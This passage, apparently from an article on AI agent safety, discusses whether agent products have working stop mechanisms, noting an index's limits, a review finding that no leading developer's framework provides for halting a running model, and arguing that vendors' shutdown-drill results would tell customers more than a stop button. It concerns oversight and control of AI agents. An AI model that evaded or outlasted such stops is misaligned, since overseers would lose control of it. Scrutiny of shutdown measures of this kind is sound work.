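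A developer may have built and tested a stop without describing it, so the lack of a description doesn't prove that an agent has no stop. The index also covers products from before the incidents of summer 2026, which led at least OpenAI to publish its plans. But Perez's own October 2026 review found that none of the leading developers' safety frameworks provides for halting a model that is already running.

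A customer also wouldn't learn much from a vendor's disclosure that it has a stop button, since a button like Slack's may not halt anything. The results of the vendor's last drill would be more useful, including how many agents and helpers were running, how long it took to stop them all, and what staff had to repair afterwards.
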